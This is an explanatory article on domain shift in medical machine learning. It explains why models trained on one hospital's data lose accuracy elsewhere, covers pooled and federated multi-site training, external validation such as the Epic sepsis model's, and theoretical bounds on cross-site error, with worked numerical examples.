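# Domain shift and the robustness of models trained on pooled or siloed institutional data

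## What are domain shift, siloed data and pooled data?

Domain shift is a difference between the data used to train a machine-learning model and the data the model is later used on. In medicine it usually appears when a model built at one hospital is used at another. Hospitals differ in their patients, equipment, treatment practices and ways of recording diagnoses, so a model that closely fits one hospital's data can make more mistakes at the next. Many models are trained on data from only one hospital because most institutions keep their records to themselves, and data kept this way is called siloed. The obvious remedy is to train on data from several institutions, either by pooling it (copying all the records into one place) or by using methods that leave the records where they are. It is less clear whether this works, and for which hospitals.

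For example, Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained models on chest X-rays from one source and tested them on X-rays from three others. One network trained on images from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston reached an AUC of 0.879 on new images from that hospital and 0.501 on images from Stanford Hospital in California.

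AUC is the chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Suppose two patients with pneumonia score 0.9 and 0.4, and two without it score 0.6 and 0.2. The sick patient scores higher in three of the four possible pairs of a sick and a well patient, so the AUC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1, so the Boston network did no better than guessing at Stanford. Such a steep fall is extreme. Gao's *Exploring Model Generalizability* summarises a systematic review in which 81% of radiology algorithms did worse on outside data, but only 24% lost 0.10 or more.

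### How hospital B can differ from hospital A

Let x be the input (an image, or a patient's recorded measurements) and y the outcome (pneumonia or not). P(x) is how common each kind of input is, and P(y) is how common each outcome is. P(y|x) is the probability of y given x, such as how likely a patient with image x is to have pneumonia. A diagnostic model estimates P(y|x). *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts* (Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues, 2025) gives the usual technical names: covariate shift for a change in P(x), prior probability shift for a change in P(y), and concept shift for a change in P(y|x).

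Differences in the inputs are the easiest to see. Scanners, exposure settings and image processing vary between hospitals, and tissue staining also varies in pathology. Rafferty and Rajan trained a separate network to identify the source of an X-ray from the image alone, and it was almost always right. Patient mix also varies: in Rafferty and Rajan's data, people over 65 made up 63% of the Spanish cases and 12% of those from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). *From Adults to Children* (2026) studies a more drastic shift, moving models from adult chest X-rays to children's.

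In the textbook version of this shift, set out in *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026), P(x) changes and P(y|x) stays fixed. A model that had learned P(y|x) perfectly would still be correct after the shift, but a real one may do badly on kinds of image that were rare or absent in its training data. *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) also distinguishes population shift, where the patients' bodies differ, from acquisition shift, where the same body yields a different image. The textbook version combines the two. Acquisition shift can break the assumption that P(y|x) is fixed. If hospital B's detector shows healthy lung in the same grey that meant fluid at hospital A, the same pixels now call for a different diagnosis. Acquisition shift can also occur within a single hospital. The Spanish X-rays came from two makes of scanner, which allows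 *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI* (2024) to vary scanner and disease frequency one at a time.

Institutions also differ in disease prevalence, the share of cases that have the condition. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) found pneumonia labels on 34.2% of X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and on 1.2% of those from the NIH. Most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans from inpatient wards, which probably explains part of the gap.

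A pure prevalence shift changes P(y) and P(y|x), but not how sick and healthy lungs look. Suppose a model flags 80% of patients with pneumonia and 10% of those without it at every hospital. Among 1,000 patients at a hospital with 34% prevalence, it flags 272 of the 340 with pneumonia and 66 of the 660 without, so about 80% of its flags are correct. At 1% prevalence, it flags 8 of the 10 with pneumonia and 99 of the 990 without, so about 7% are correct.

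A change in disease prevalence harms a model's calibration, the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. If a model gives 100 patients a 20% risk of disease, about 20 of them should have it; if only 5 do, the model overstates the risk fourfold. AUC does not detect this error because it depends only on the order of the scores. In *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts*, Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues (2023) simulated such shifts in 30 medical image tasks. Calibration worsened as prevalence moved away from its training value, and decision thresholds tuned on the old data were no longer the best. An estimate of the new prevalence was enough to restore calibration, without any newly labelled images.

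Changed inputs can also make a model's decision threshold unsuitable even when the model still ranks patients well. The chest X-ray model in *NeuroPlast* was trained on X-rays of children in Guangzhou, and its accuracy fell from 97.9% to 79.5% on images from Qatar and Bangladesh. Its AUC on those images was still 0.949, so it ranked patients well, but it predicted pneumonia too often.

Differences in care pathways cause a kind of shift that is harder to correct, in which P(y|x) itself differs because hospitals treat the same patient differently. Lasko, Strobl and Stead (2023), in *Why Do Probabilistic Clinical Models Fail To Transport Between Sites?*, describe a well-known example, a 1997 model of death from pneumonia among hospital patients. Patients who also had asthma survived more often than others because they were more likely to go straight to intensive care, so asthma predicted survival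 in the data. Lasko and colleagues treat this as a case of asking a model the wrong question, since its users wanted to know who could safely go home. But the example also shows how treatment affects P(y|x). At a hospital without that route to intensive care, asthma might well predict death instead.

Test ordering has a similar effect. Doctors order many tests because they already suspect something, so the presence of a result is itself informative, and how informative depends on local habits. Disease can also look different when patients first arrive. *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks* (2024) gives the example of a group that is diagnosed late, so the same condition looks more severe. Hospitals whose patients come late would differ in the same way.

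Domain shift can also happen within one hospital over time. Lasko and colleagues therefore count the same hospital at a later date as a new site, and a study by Fernández-Narro and colleagues supports this view. In records from 2008 to 2019 at the Boston hospital in the opening case, they found an abrupt change when the international system of diagnosis codes switched from ICD-9 to ICD-10. Models that predicted deaths in hospital did worse across that switch.

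The last difference is in the labels. The same image of the same patient can be labelled differently, which again changes P(y|x) in the model's data. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check 20 pneumonia labels from each hospital. The radiologists accepted 9 and 8 of the Boston labels, and 7 and 3 of the Stanford ones. Cohen, Hashir and colleagues (2020), in *On the limits of cross-domain generalization in automated X-ray prediction*, found that for "infiltration", a vague term for a shadow on the lung, the ranking was reversed between the Spanish and NIH collections. They conclude that labels, more than images, explain why chest X-ray models perform poorly on data from other institutions. Labels may not fully explain the Boston–Stanford case, because the same program extracted them from the radiologists' reports at both hospitals. The radiologists may still have had different reporting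 habits.

The problem also arises when the label is a drawn outline. Castro and colleagues point out that a model trained on hand-drawn tumour outlines learns one team's way of drawing, which may not match the tumour's true edge. Such outlines are usually compared using the Dice score, which is twice the area of their overlap divided by the sum of their areas. Suppose hospital A's radiologists draw tightly and mark 80 pixels, while hospital B's include a margin and mark 120, including the same 80. The Dice score is 2 × 80 / (80 + 120) = 0.8. A model that reproduced hospital A's outline perfectly would therefore score only 0.8 on this image when judged against hospital B's. Castro and colleagues see no clear remedy other than reconciling the labels or redoing some of them.

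### Why the data stays in silos

Privacy rules and research ethics often forbid hospitals to share identifiable patient information, as *Safeguarding biomedical AI* notes, and national borders make sharing harder. Changing privacy law alone would not solve the problem. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) lists other obstacles: somebody must pay for central storage and computing, the partners must sign many agreements, and one big database gives attackers a single target. Some owners also withhold data for competitive reasons. Siloed samples are therefore small. Even California, the state with the most new cancer cases, had only about 10% of the over 2 million diagnosed in the United States in 2025.

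Records that institutions do share may not be compatible. *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology* (Wang and Odabachian, 2026) describes how makers of pathology slide scanners use their own file formats, including SVS, NDPI and MRXS. Lasko and colleagues note that two hospitals can use the same coding system for laboratory tests and still give equivalent tests different codes. A model then treats equivalent tests as different ones, so a difference in coding can look like a difference between patients.

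### The ways to train

Whatever the source of the data, the default training method is empirical risk minimisation, which adjusts the model to make its average error over all training cases as low as possible. This average can be low even when the model does badly at a hospital that contributed few cases. With 900 cases from hospital A and 100 from hospital B, an error of 0.1 at A and 0.5 at B averages 0.14. Lowering the error at A by 0.01 reduces that average as much as lowering the error at B by 0.09.

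A single-site model applies this recipe to one institution's records, while a pooled model applies it to records that several institutions have copied into one place. A federated model does not require this copying. Each site trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the resulting parameters, the numbers inside the model, to a coordinating server, which combines them and sends the merged model back for another round. *Federated learning frameworks* distinguishes this from combining the results of analyses that each site ran alone. The European Health Data Space, an EU scheme for exchanging health data across borders, is testing a federated design, according to *The limits of privacy enhancement in healthcare federated learning*. Ellrott and colleagues warn that the federated approach moves the privacy risk rather than eliminating it, because model updates can also reveal something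 about patients.

A hospital can also take a shared model, pooled or federated, and continue training it on local records, which is called fine-tuning. This is appealing when the hospital's data really do differ, for example because of an unusual scanner. Cohen and colleagues advise against it for chest X-rays. On their evidence, the fine-tuned model is probably learning the hospital's labelling habits, and a test against that hospital's own labels would show this as an improvement.

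### Two claims to keep apart

Suppose hospitals A, B and C train a model together, and hospital D does not take part. One claim about multi-site training is that the joint model will do better at D than a model trained only on A's data. Another is that it will do better on A's new patients than A's own model. Either claim can be true without the other. Lasko and colleagues describe a pattern familiar to people who build models from hospital records. A model fails at a second site, and adding that site's data fixes the failure, but performance can then be "back to nearly random" at a third site that contributed no data.

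In *What Do We Mean by Generalization in Federated Learning?*, Yuan, Morningstar and colleagues (2021) measure how much worse a model performs at sites that took no part in its training. They exclude some sites entirely, commonly a fifth, and hold out some cases at each remaining site. The participation gap is the model's error at the excluded sites minus its error on the held-out cases at the participating sites. For example, errors of 16% and 10% give a gap of 6 points. If every site had the same distribution of data, the expected gap would be zero. Yuan and colleagues found clear gaps in six image and text tasks. *FedFA* (2023) adds that most earlier federated methods had aimed only to perform well at participating sites.

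Yuan and colleagues suggest that the participation gap also measures a site's incentive to join. This holds for a site whose only alternative is to use the joint model as an outsider, because the gap compares one model's performance at sites that joined and sites that did not. But a hospital with plenty of records could instead train a model on them alone, and the gap does not account for that option. To judge whether joining is worthwhile, the hospital has to test the joint model against its own on the same new patients.

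## How much accuracy do models lose at a new institution, and how is the loss measured?

Researchers usually measure the loss by testing a model on new cases from an institution that supplied training data (an internal test) and on cases from an institution that did not (an external test), then subtracting the external score from the internal one. *External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022), the review that Gao summarises, collected such pairs of scores for 86 algorithms. On a scale from 0 to 1, the loss was at least 0.05 for 42 of the 86, so the median loss was below 0.05.

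Yu and colleagues found no association between the size of the loss and any study characteristic they examined. In a passage quoted in Radiology Business' *Most imaging AI algorithms perform unimpressively in external validation exercises*, they add that the number of institutions in the training data had no statistically significant effect on external performance. This is only weak evidence against multi-site training. The algorithms dealt with different diseases and body parts, and the external datasets were mostly small, so the analysis could easily have missed a real benefit.

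A more recent review suggests the opposite, but on even less evidence. Suleman, Mursaleen and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, looked for studies of CT or MRI models that reported both internal and external tests. They screened 318 titles and abstracts, discarded 211 for having no external test, and ultimately included six studies. The median fall in AUC was about 0.03. Models trained at several centres tended to lose less, but each study covered a different task, so the review cannot separate the effect of the centres from that of the task.

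External tests are still uncommon. *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis* (Brak, Kaymakcioglu and colleagues, 2026) found them in only 18.8% of 213 studies. *Clinical predictions using artificial intelligence in neurosurgery and its subspecialties* (Ghimire, Chari and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 1,063 studies and found that 58% had only internal validation or none.

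In Ghimire and colleagues' review, the average AUC was 0.86, both for all studies and for those that tested a model on another site's patients or on later patients. The two averages cover different models doing different tasks, so the match doesn't show that the models lost no accuracy. The 95% prediction interval is more useful. It ran from 0.68 to 0.94, the range in which a new study's true AUC should fall 95% of the time.

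### Changing only the scanner

These reviews cannot isolate the cause of the losses, because a new hospital usually differs in its patients, scanners and labels at once. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, tried to isolate the scanner's effect. They split each of seven public datasets into two groups by scanner manufacturer, such as GE and Siemens. Within each group, they used two thirds of the patients for training, a sixth for tuning and a sixth for testing. They trained one model per group, tested it on both groups, and repeated everything ten times with different random splits.

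AUC fell in 10 of the 13 results that Guo and colleagues list. The average change was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. They suggest that the difference comes from how freely scan settings vary. An MRI operator chooses timings and angles (echo time, repetition time, flip angle) that directly change the contrast between tissues, and in the breast dataset these differed between GE and Siemens scans. CT settings, such as slice thickness and dose, are much more standardised.

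Little evidence supports the ranking, though the explanation is plausible. There were only two MRI datasets and one X-ray dataset, and one result dominates the MRI average. A prostate model trained on Siemens scans fell from 0.791 to 0.505 on other makers' scans. The other three MRI results average −0.034, close to the CT figure. An appendix to the same paper describes the opposite pattern for prostate scans, with Siemens-trained models performing well on other makers' scans. The comparison also doesn't fully isolate the effect of the scanner, because the prostate scans came from three Dutch centres and a different make of scanner may also have meant a different hospital.

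### The Epic sepsis model

A model already in use at hundreds of hospitals lost much more accuracy. Epic Systems, which sells hospital record software, built it to warn of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic developed the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters from three health systems, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic’s Sepsis Prediction Model*. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan and reported an AUC of 0.63 in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*. The model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, although it raised an alert in 18% of all stays.

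Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the external test changed the evaluation method as well as the hospital, so the new hospital alone doesn't explain the difference. University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a clinical definition and excluded scores that came after treatment had begun.

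The timing of the predictions counted can affect measured accuracy more than most changes of hospital do. *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles, study finds* (Becker's Hospital Review) describes a later Michigan study in which the model correctly identified high-risk patients 87% of the time when the researchers counted predictions from the whole stay. The figure fell to 62% when they counted only predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% when they counted only those made before anyone had ordered a blood culture. The researchers suspect that some of the model's inputs reflect clinicians' suspicion of sepsis.

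Performance also varied by hospital. External tests of this first version have given AUCs from 0.47 to 0.83, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* compared nine hospitals and found that the model performed worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. This may be because sepsis is harder to distinguish from a very sick patient's other problems.

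Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022, which each hospital can fine-tune. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it at four US health systems and found AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version at the same places. All four had fine-tuned it first, so the study cannot show how well the model performs at a new hospital without local data. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 health care organisations still had the old one.

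### What a fair comparison needs

The new version did best at the two health systems whose patients were less complex. AUC depends partly on the patients a model is tested on, so it can overstate the model's quality as easily as understate it.

A model's AUC can stay the same at a new hospital even though the model has become less accurate, if more of the cases there are easy to detect. Suppose half the pneumonia patients at hospital A are severely ill and half have mild disease. A model scores a severe case above a random healthy patient 95% of the time and a mild case 75% of the time, so its AUC is the average of the two, 0.85. At hospital B, 90% of the pneumonia patients are severely ill, and the model does worse on both groups, with 88% for severe cases and 58% for mild ones, which is little better than guessing. Its AUC is still 0.9 × 0.88 + 0.1 × 0.58 = 0.85. If the model had performed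 as well on each group as it did at hospital A, its AUC would have been 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.75 = 0.93.

AUC can also fall when nothing is wrong with the model. At a hospital where only 10% of the cases are severe, the model with its original skill would score 0.77, a fall of 0.08. *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) offers a partial check by comparing the observed AUC with the AUC the model would have at the new site if its predicted risks were correct there. Both figures use the same patients, so a gap between them suggests that the predicted risks are wrong.

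*A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (2024) argues that changes in patient mix should affect AUC more for prognosis than for diagnosis. A disease produces its signs, so a change in prevalence alone doesn't alter how common those signs are among sick patients or among healthy ones, and AUC stays the same. (The example above is not a pure prevalence shift, because B's sick patients are sicker.) A prognostic model predicts a later outcome from causes such as age, and a change in the spread of ages changes how easy patients are to rank. Consistent with this, in 1,170 external tests of 342 published models, the variance of the change in AUC was about eight times as large for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, although only 16 of the tests involved diagnostic models.

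A more direct remedy is to train a second model at the new site and test both models on the same patients. The scanner experiments allow this comparison because Guo and colleagues trained a model on each half of the data. The table shows the usual measure of loss (the outside model's internal score minus its external score) and how far the outside model scored below the local one.

| Images tested | Local model's AUC | Outside model's AUC | Shortfall against local model | Usual loss |
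|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prostate MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.657 | 0.134 | 0.035 |
| Prostate MRI, other makers | 0.692 | 0.505 | 0.187 | 0.286 |
| Breast MRI, GE | 0.836 | 0.796 | 0.040 | −0.005 |
| Breast MRI, Siemens | 0.791 | 0.764 | 0.027 | 0.072 |
| Chest X-ray, maker 3 | 0.898 | 0.801 | 0.097 | 0.116 |
| Chest X-ray, maker 5 | 0.917 | 0.880 | 0.037 | 0.018 |

On GE images, the breast model trained on Siemens images had an AUC 0.040 lower than a model trained on GE images. The usual measure, the drop in a model's performance from its original images to new ones, misses this loss because the GE images were easier, and the model's AUC rose by 0.005. The breast results varied greatly between runs, so the exact figures are unreliable. For prostate scans, comparison with a model trained on the new images shows a serious loss in both directions, whereas the usual measure shows it in only one.

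A local model can give a poor estimate of the achievable accuracy if the site has few cases. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for studying real-world shifts, also uses models trained on a mixture of the old and new data. On the datasets that allowed this, these models did well on both the old and new test sets, so the new cases were not inherently harder.

Comparison with a model trained on the target data sometimes shows that domain shift is not the cause of poor accuracy. *WILDS* describes models that used New York police records to predict whether a pedestrian stopped on suspicion of carrying a weapon had one. The models did much worse in some locations and for some racial groups, and training specifically on those locations or groups did not help. The likely cause was noisier data, perhaps a result of biased policing, and adding records from elsewhere would not obviously fix that.

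When data come from several sites, the accuracy estimate also depends on how the data are split. The standard method, K-fold cross-validation, shuffles all the cases, divides them into K parts, and tests on each part after training on the others. Every hospital then contributes to both training and testing, so the result says little about accuracy at a hospital outside the group. Leave-one-site-out testing holds back each whole site in turn. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) compared the two methods on 103,438 heart recordings from five sources. K-fold estimates were systematically too high for new sources, even with data from several sources. Leaving out a source gave estimates with almost no bias, but they varied more.

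A leave-one-site-out test can show that a joint model does well at new hospitals, but not whether the diversity of its training data is the reason. If hospital A's model trains on 10,000 cases and the joint model trains on 30,000 from A, B and C, the extra volume alone may explain an improvement. A size-matched comparison would train the joint model on about 3,333 cases from each hospital. The number of sick patients should match too, since prevalence can differ widely between hospitals. Hospital A also needs the unmatched comparison to decide whether to join, since joining would give it a model trained on all 30,000 cases.

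Averaging over hospitals can obscure a loss at one of them. If a joint model raises AUC by 0.04 at three hospitals and lowers it by 0.06 at a fourth, the average is still a gain of 0.015. A fair report therefore gives the result for the worst site.

AUC does not depend on the decision threshold, so the threshold has to be checked separately. In one study that Suleman and colleagues reviewed, a model for neck fractures still found about 85% of the fractures in an external group of older patients. But the share of fracture-free patients that it correctly cleared fell from 94% to 70%, so false alarms rose from 6 to 30 per 100 such patients. With the new Epic model, the threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases was a score of 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed more cases. Testing a model at the old threshold and again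 at one reset on local patients shows how much of the error a hospital can fix by changing the threshold and how much comes from a loss of ranking ability.

Testing a model on more patients does little to show how it will perform at a new site if the patients come from only a few sites. The test of the new Epic model covered 227,091 encounters, and the margin of error on each health system's AUC was only about 0.01. That margin applies to other patients at the same health system. An estimate for a fifth health system has to be based on just four AUCs (0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92). If these are a random draw from a normal distribution, the 95% prediction interval for the fifth runs from about 0.71 to the maximum of 1.

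## Why would data from several institutions make a model more robust?

The number of sites limits both what a model can learn and how precisely researchers can test it. Data from several institutions can help a model in four ways. It adds cases. It covers more kinds of patients and equipment, so a new hospital is more likely to resemble one in the training data. It also makes the model rely less on features that predict disease at some hospitals but not at others, and it averages out the peculiarities of individual hospitals. A single hospital could supply more cases, but the other three benefits require several hospitals.

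### More cases and wider coverage

Extra cases reduce sampling error, which arises because a model is trained on only a finite sample of patients. *Extending Rademacher Complexity-Based Generalization Theory to Domain Generalization* (Wang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) restates a standard bound on the gap between a model's error on its training cases and its error on new ones. Part of the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of training cases, so four times as many cases halve that part. The bound assumes that the new cases come from the same distribution as the training cases. More data from hospital A therefore brings a model closer to the best one for A, which may still be a poor model for hospital B.

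Data from several institutions can cover more kinds of input, and a model tends to do worst on kinds that were rare or absent in training. Suppose there are ten equally common makes of scanner and each hospital uses one. With one training hospital, the chance that a new hospital's make is in the training data is 10%. It rises to 41% with five training hospitals, 65% with ten and 88% with twenty. Each extra hospital adds less than the one before, because its make is more likely to be in the data already.

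Coverage is enough only if the same input should get the same label everywhere. Zhu, Deng and colleagues (2025) point out in *Domain Generalization Under Posterior Drift* that this is true of most image benchmarks in the field. A photograph and a painting of a dog look different, but one classifier can label both correctly. They argue that this is why more elaborate methods have struggled to beat simple pooling on those benchmarks. The condition doesn't hold when hospitals label the same X-ray differently.

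### Artefacts that vary between sites

In this section, an artefact is any feature of the data that comes from a hospital's equipment or procedures rather than from the disease. For example, if technicians put a marker on portable X-rays and the sickest patients get portable X-rays, the marker predicts disease. This is a spurious correlation, a link between a feature and the label that holds in the training data but not in general. A model that relies on it instead of on signs of the disease has learned a shortcut.

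A small example shows how a second hospital can remove a shortcut. Let y be +1 for a sick patient and −1 for a healthy one, with equal numbers of each. The model sees two measurements:

- disease signal = y + noise
- artefact = a·y + noise

The two noise terms are independent and normally distributed, with variance 1. The number a is the strength of the artefact at a given hospital. At a = 1 the artefact is as informative as the disease signal, at a = 0 it is useless, and at a = −1 it tends to indicate the wrong diagnosis. A linear model multiplies each measurement by a weight, adds the results and predicts disease if the total is positive.

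A model trained at a hospital where a = 1 weights the two measurements equally, because they are equally informative there. For a sick patient, their sum averages 2 with a standard deviation of √2, so it is positive about 92% of the time. At a hospital where a = −1, the averages of the two measurements cancel, so the sum is only noise and the model's accuracy is 50%.

If the model is trained on equal amounts of data from both hospitals, the artefact's weight falls to zero, because the artefact is associated with disease at one hospital and with its absence at the other, and so predicts nothing on average. The disease signal alone gives about 84% accuracy at both hospitals. This improvement doesn't depend on having more cases, so it would also appear in a size-matched comparison.

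With some mixtures, the artefact still influences the model. A linear model fitted by least squares gives the artefact a weight of m/(1 + v) relative to the disease signal, where m is the mean of a over the training cases and v is its variance. The table shows the resulting accuracy at three kinds of hospital.

| Training data | Weight on artefact | Accuracy where a = 1 | Accuracy where a = 0 | Accuracy where a = −1 |
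|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, a = 1 | 1 | 92% | 76% | 50% |
| Two equal hospitals, a = 1 and a = 0.5 | 0.71 | 92% | 79% | 59% |
| 90% of cases from a = 1, 10% from a = −1 | 0.59 | 91% | 81% | 64% |
| Two equal hospitals, a = 1 and a = −1 | 0 | 84% | 84% | 84% |

Pooling helps little if a has the same sign at every training site. With a = 1 everywhere, the weight stays at 1 however many hospitals there are. With a = 1 at one hospital and a = 0.5 at another, the model still relies heavily on the artefact and does only slightly better than chance at sites where the artefact is reversed. Unequal amounts of data also reduce the benefit of pooling, because the larger hospital counts for more in ordinary training (empirical risk minimisation).

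The example also separates the two claims about multi-site training. A hospital outside the group gains if its artefact is weak or reversed. But both participating hospitals lose accuracy, because the artefact is informative at each of them and each could have reached 92% with its own model. (At the hospital where a = −1, the local model would count the artefact as evidence against disease.) The shared model has to give up that information to work elsewhere.

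A neural network may avoid that loss of accuracy. If it can identify the hospital from the image, as Rafferty and Rajan's network almost always could, it can learn to interpret the artefact one way for one hospital and the opposite way for the other. It would then score 92% at both, but it might interpret the artefact the wrong way at a new hospital. High accuracy on new cases from the training hospitals is therefore no evidence that a pooled model has stopped using shortcuts. Pooling can even create a new shortcut if prevalence differs between the hospitals.

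### Averaging over real differences

Some differences between hospitals are not artefacts. A raised blood marker may really mean more risk at one hospital than at another, because the patients or treatments differ. Suppose the size of this effect varies between hospitals with standard deviation τ. A model estimates it from N cases split equally among k randomly chosen hospitals, with noise of standard deviation σ in each case. If the model then uses this estimate at a new hospital, its expected squared error is

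τ²(1 + 1/k) + σ²/N

The formula adds up three sources of error. The first is the new hospital's difference from the overall average (τ²). The second is the training hospitals' differences from that average, which partly cancel (τ²/k). The third is sampling error (σ²/N).

With τ = 0.3, σ = 1 and N = 10,000, the squared error is 0.180 for one hospital, 0.113 for four and 0.099 for ten. Sampling error contributes only 0.0001 to each figure, so adding cases from the same hospital barely helps. A million cases from one hospital would still leave the error at 0.180, while 100 cases spread over four hospitals would bring it to about 0.123. The gains from adding hospitals level off, with forty giving 0.092, and no number of hospitals can bring the error below τ², which is 0.09.

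Adding cases helps more than adding hospitals when the hospitals are much alike and cases are few. With τ = 0.03 and 100 cases, spreading the cases over ten hospitals instead of one lowers the squared error only from 0.0118 to 0.0110. Collecting 1,000 cases at one hospital lowers it to 0.0028.

For a hospital inside the group, the comparison is with its own estimate. If each of the k hospitals has n cases, the local estimate has a squared error of σ²/n and the pooled one has τ²(1 − 1/k) + σ²/(kn). Some algebra shows that the pooled estimate is better only if n is less than σ²/τ², however many partners there are. That is 11 cases when τ = 0.3 and 1,111 when τ = 0.03. So the case for joining is strongest for small hospitals that resemble their partners. (A weighted mixture of the two estimates would do better than either.)

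A model can't get below the floor of τ² at a new hospital without some information about that hospital. Zhu and colleagues analyse this for classifiers when P(y|x), the probability of the outcome given the input, varies between sites. Suppose hospitals A and B contribute equally, and radiologists label a certain kind of image as pneumonia 90% of the time at A and 20% of the time at B. The pooled rate is 55%, so a pooled model predicts pneumonia for all such images. It is wrong 10% of the time at A and 80% at B, an average of 45%. A model that also took the hospital as an input would be wrong 10% of the time at A and 20% at B, an average of 15%.

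Zhu and colleagues prove that a pooled model is at a disadvantage in such cases even with unlimited data. The loss is largest when the best answer is clear-cut at each site but differs between sites. The extra information can be the hospital's name, a description of the site, or a batch of its unlabelled cases, as long as it reveals how P(y|x) differs there. If two hospitals have identical images but different labelling habits, unlabelled images can't reveal that difference.

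### A bound on the error at another hospital

These examples assume particular kinds of difference between hospitals. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a bound that makes no such assumption. For a yes-or-no prediction by a model trained at hospital A, and leaving out a term for sampling error, it is

error at B ≤ error at A + disagreement gap + λ

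The disagreement gap measures how differently the inputs are distributed at the two hospitals. Any two models of the type in question disagree with each other at some rate at A and at some rate at B. The gap is the largest difference between those two rates over all pairs of such models, and it can be estimated without labels. λ is the lowest sum of errors at A and B that any single model of this type can achieve. It is large if no such model does well at both.

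The proof compares the trained model with that best joint model. The trained model's error at B is at most its rate of disagreement with the joint model at B plus the joint model's error there. The disagreement rate at B is at most their disagreement rate at A plus the disagreement gap. The disagreement rate at A is at most the sum of the two models' errors at A. Combining these inequalities gives the bound.

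The artefact example shows how loose the bound can be. The model trained where a = 1 has an error of 0.079 there. The best joint model uses only the disease signal, so λ is 0.159 + 0.159, or about 0.317. A model that uses only the disease signal and one that uses only the artefact disagree on 27% of cases at the first hospital and 73% at the second, so the disagreement gap is at least 0.466. The bound on the error at the second hospital is the sum of these three terms, which is at least 0.862, while the actual error there is 0.5, the same as guessing.

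Ben-David and colleagues extend the bound to several training sites in two ways. One version uses a weighted average of the gaps between each site and the target. The other uses the gap between the target and the weighted mixture of all the sites. The mixture version can be much tighter, and it formalizes the coverage argument. If half of a new hospital's patients resemble A's and half resemble B's, an equal mixture of A and B may match it well even though neither does alone. However, the mixture version needs one model that works for both the mixture and the target.

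Reweighting the sites to match a target increases sampling error, which is lowest when every case counts equally. Suppose hospital A has 9,000 cases and hospital B has 1,000, and training gives each hospital half the total weight. By the formula in the bound, sampling error is then as large as with about 3,600 equally weighted cases instead of 10,000.

Adding a hospital can also move the training data away from the target data. Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) give a simple case in *The Data Addition Dilemma*, using some measure of the distance between distributions. Suppose 1,000 cases are at a distance of 0.05 from the target data, and a new source adds 3,000 cases at a distance of 0.25. If the combined distance is an average weighted by the number of cases, it is 0.20. In practice, the differences between sources can partly cancel, so the combined distance may be smaller. Shen and colleagues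 prove that adding the new source still increases the distance if that source is far enough from the target to outweigh the cancelling. Whether accuracy also falls depends on how much the model gains from having four times as many cases.

Ben-David and colleagues also show that a site minimises their bound by ignoring other sites' data once it has more than d/g² labelled cases of its own, where d measures the model's complexity and g is the total gap between the sites, including λ. This threshold has the same form as σ²/τ² in the averaging example. They illustrate it with values close to those in their experiments, which classified Amazon product reviews as positive or negative. With d = 1,601 and g = 0.715, the threshold is about 3,130 reviews, beyond which even unlimited data from another product category would not lower the bound.

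That threshold is not a guide for hospitals, because complexity measures of this kind can run into the millions for neural networks. With d at one million and the same gap, the formula gives about two million cases. The formula is still useful for showing that sharing remains worthwhile up to a larger number of cases when the model is more complex or the hospitals are more similar.

### How many hospitals are enough?

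Another line of theory treats hospitals as a random sample. In *Domain Generalization by Marginal Transfer Learning*, Blanchard, Deshmukh and colleagues (2017) assume that all sites, including the new one, are drawn at random from the same population, and that each site's cases are then drawn from that site's own distribution. Their motivating problem was sorting blood cells by type, with each patient's blood sample as a separate site. The classifier adapts to a new sample using its unlabelled cells.

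Their result bounds the difference between the average training error and the expected error at a new site. Under favourable smoothness conditions, with k sites and n cases at each, the bound has two main terms, proportional to √(log k / n) and 1/√k. Adding cases at each site shrinks only the first term. Halving the second requires four times as many sites.

Setting all the constants to 1 gives a rough idea of the trade-off. With 100,000 cases in total, ten sites of 10,000 give 0.015 + 0.316 = 0.331, and a hundred sites of 1,000 give 0.068 + 0.100 = 0.168. The true constants are different, but as in the averaging example, the number of sites is the limiting factor once each site has a reasonable number of cases.

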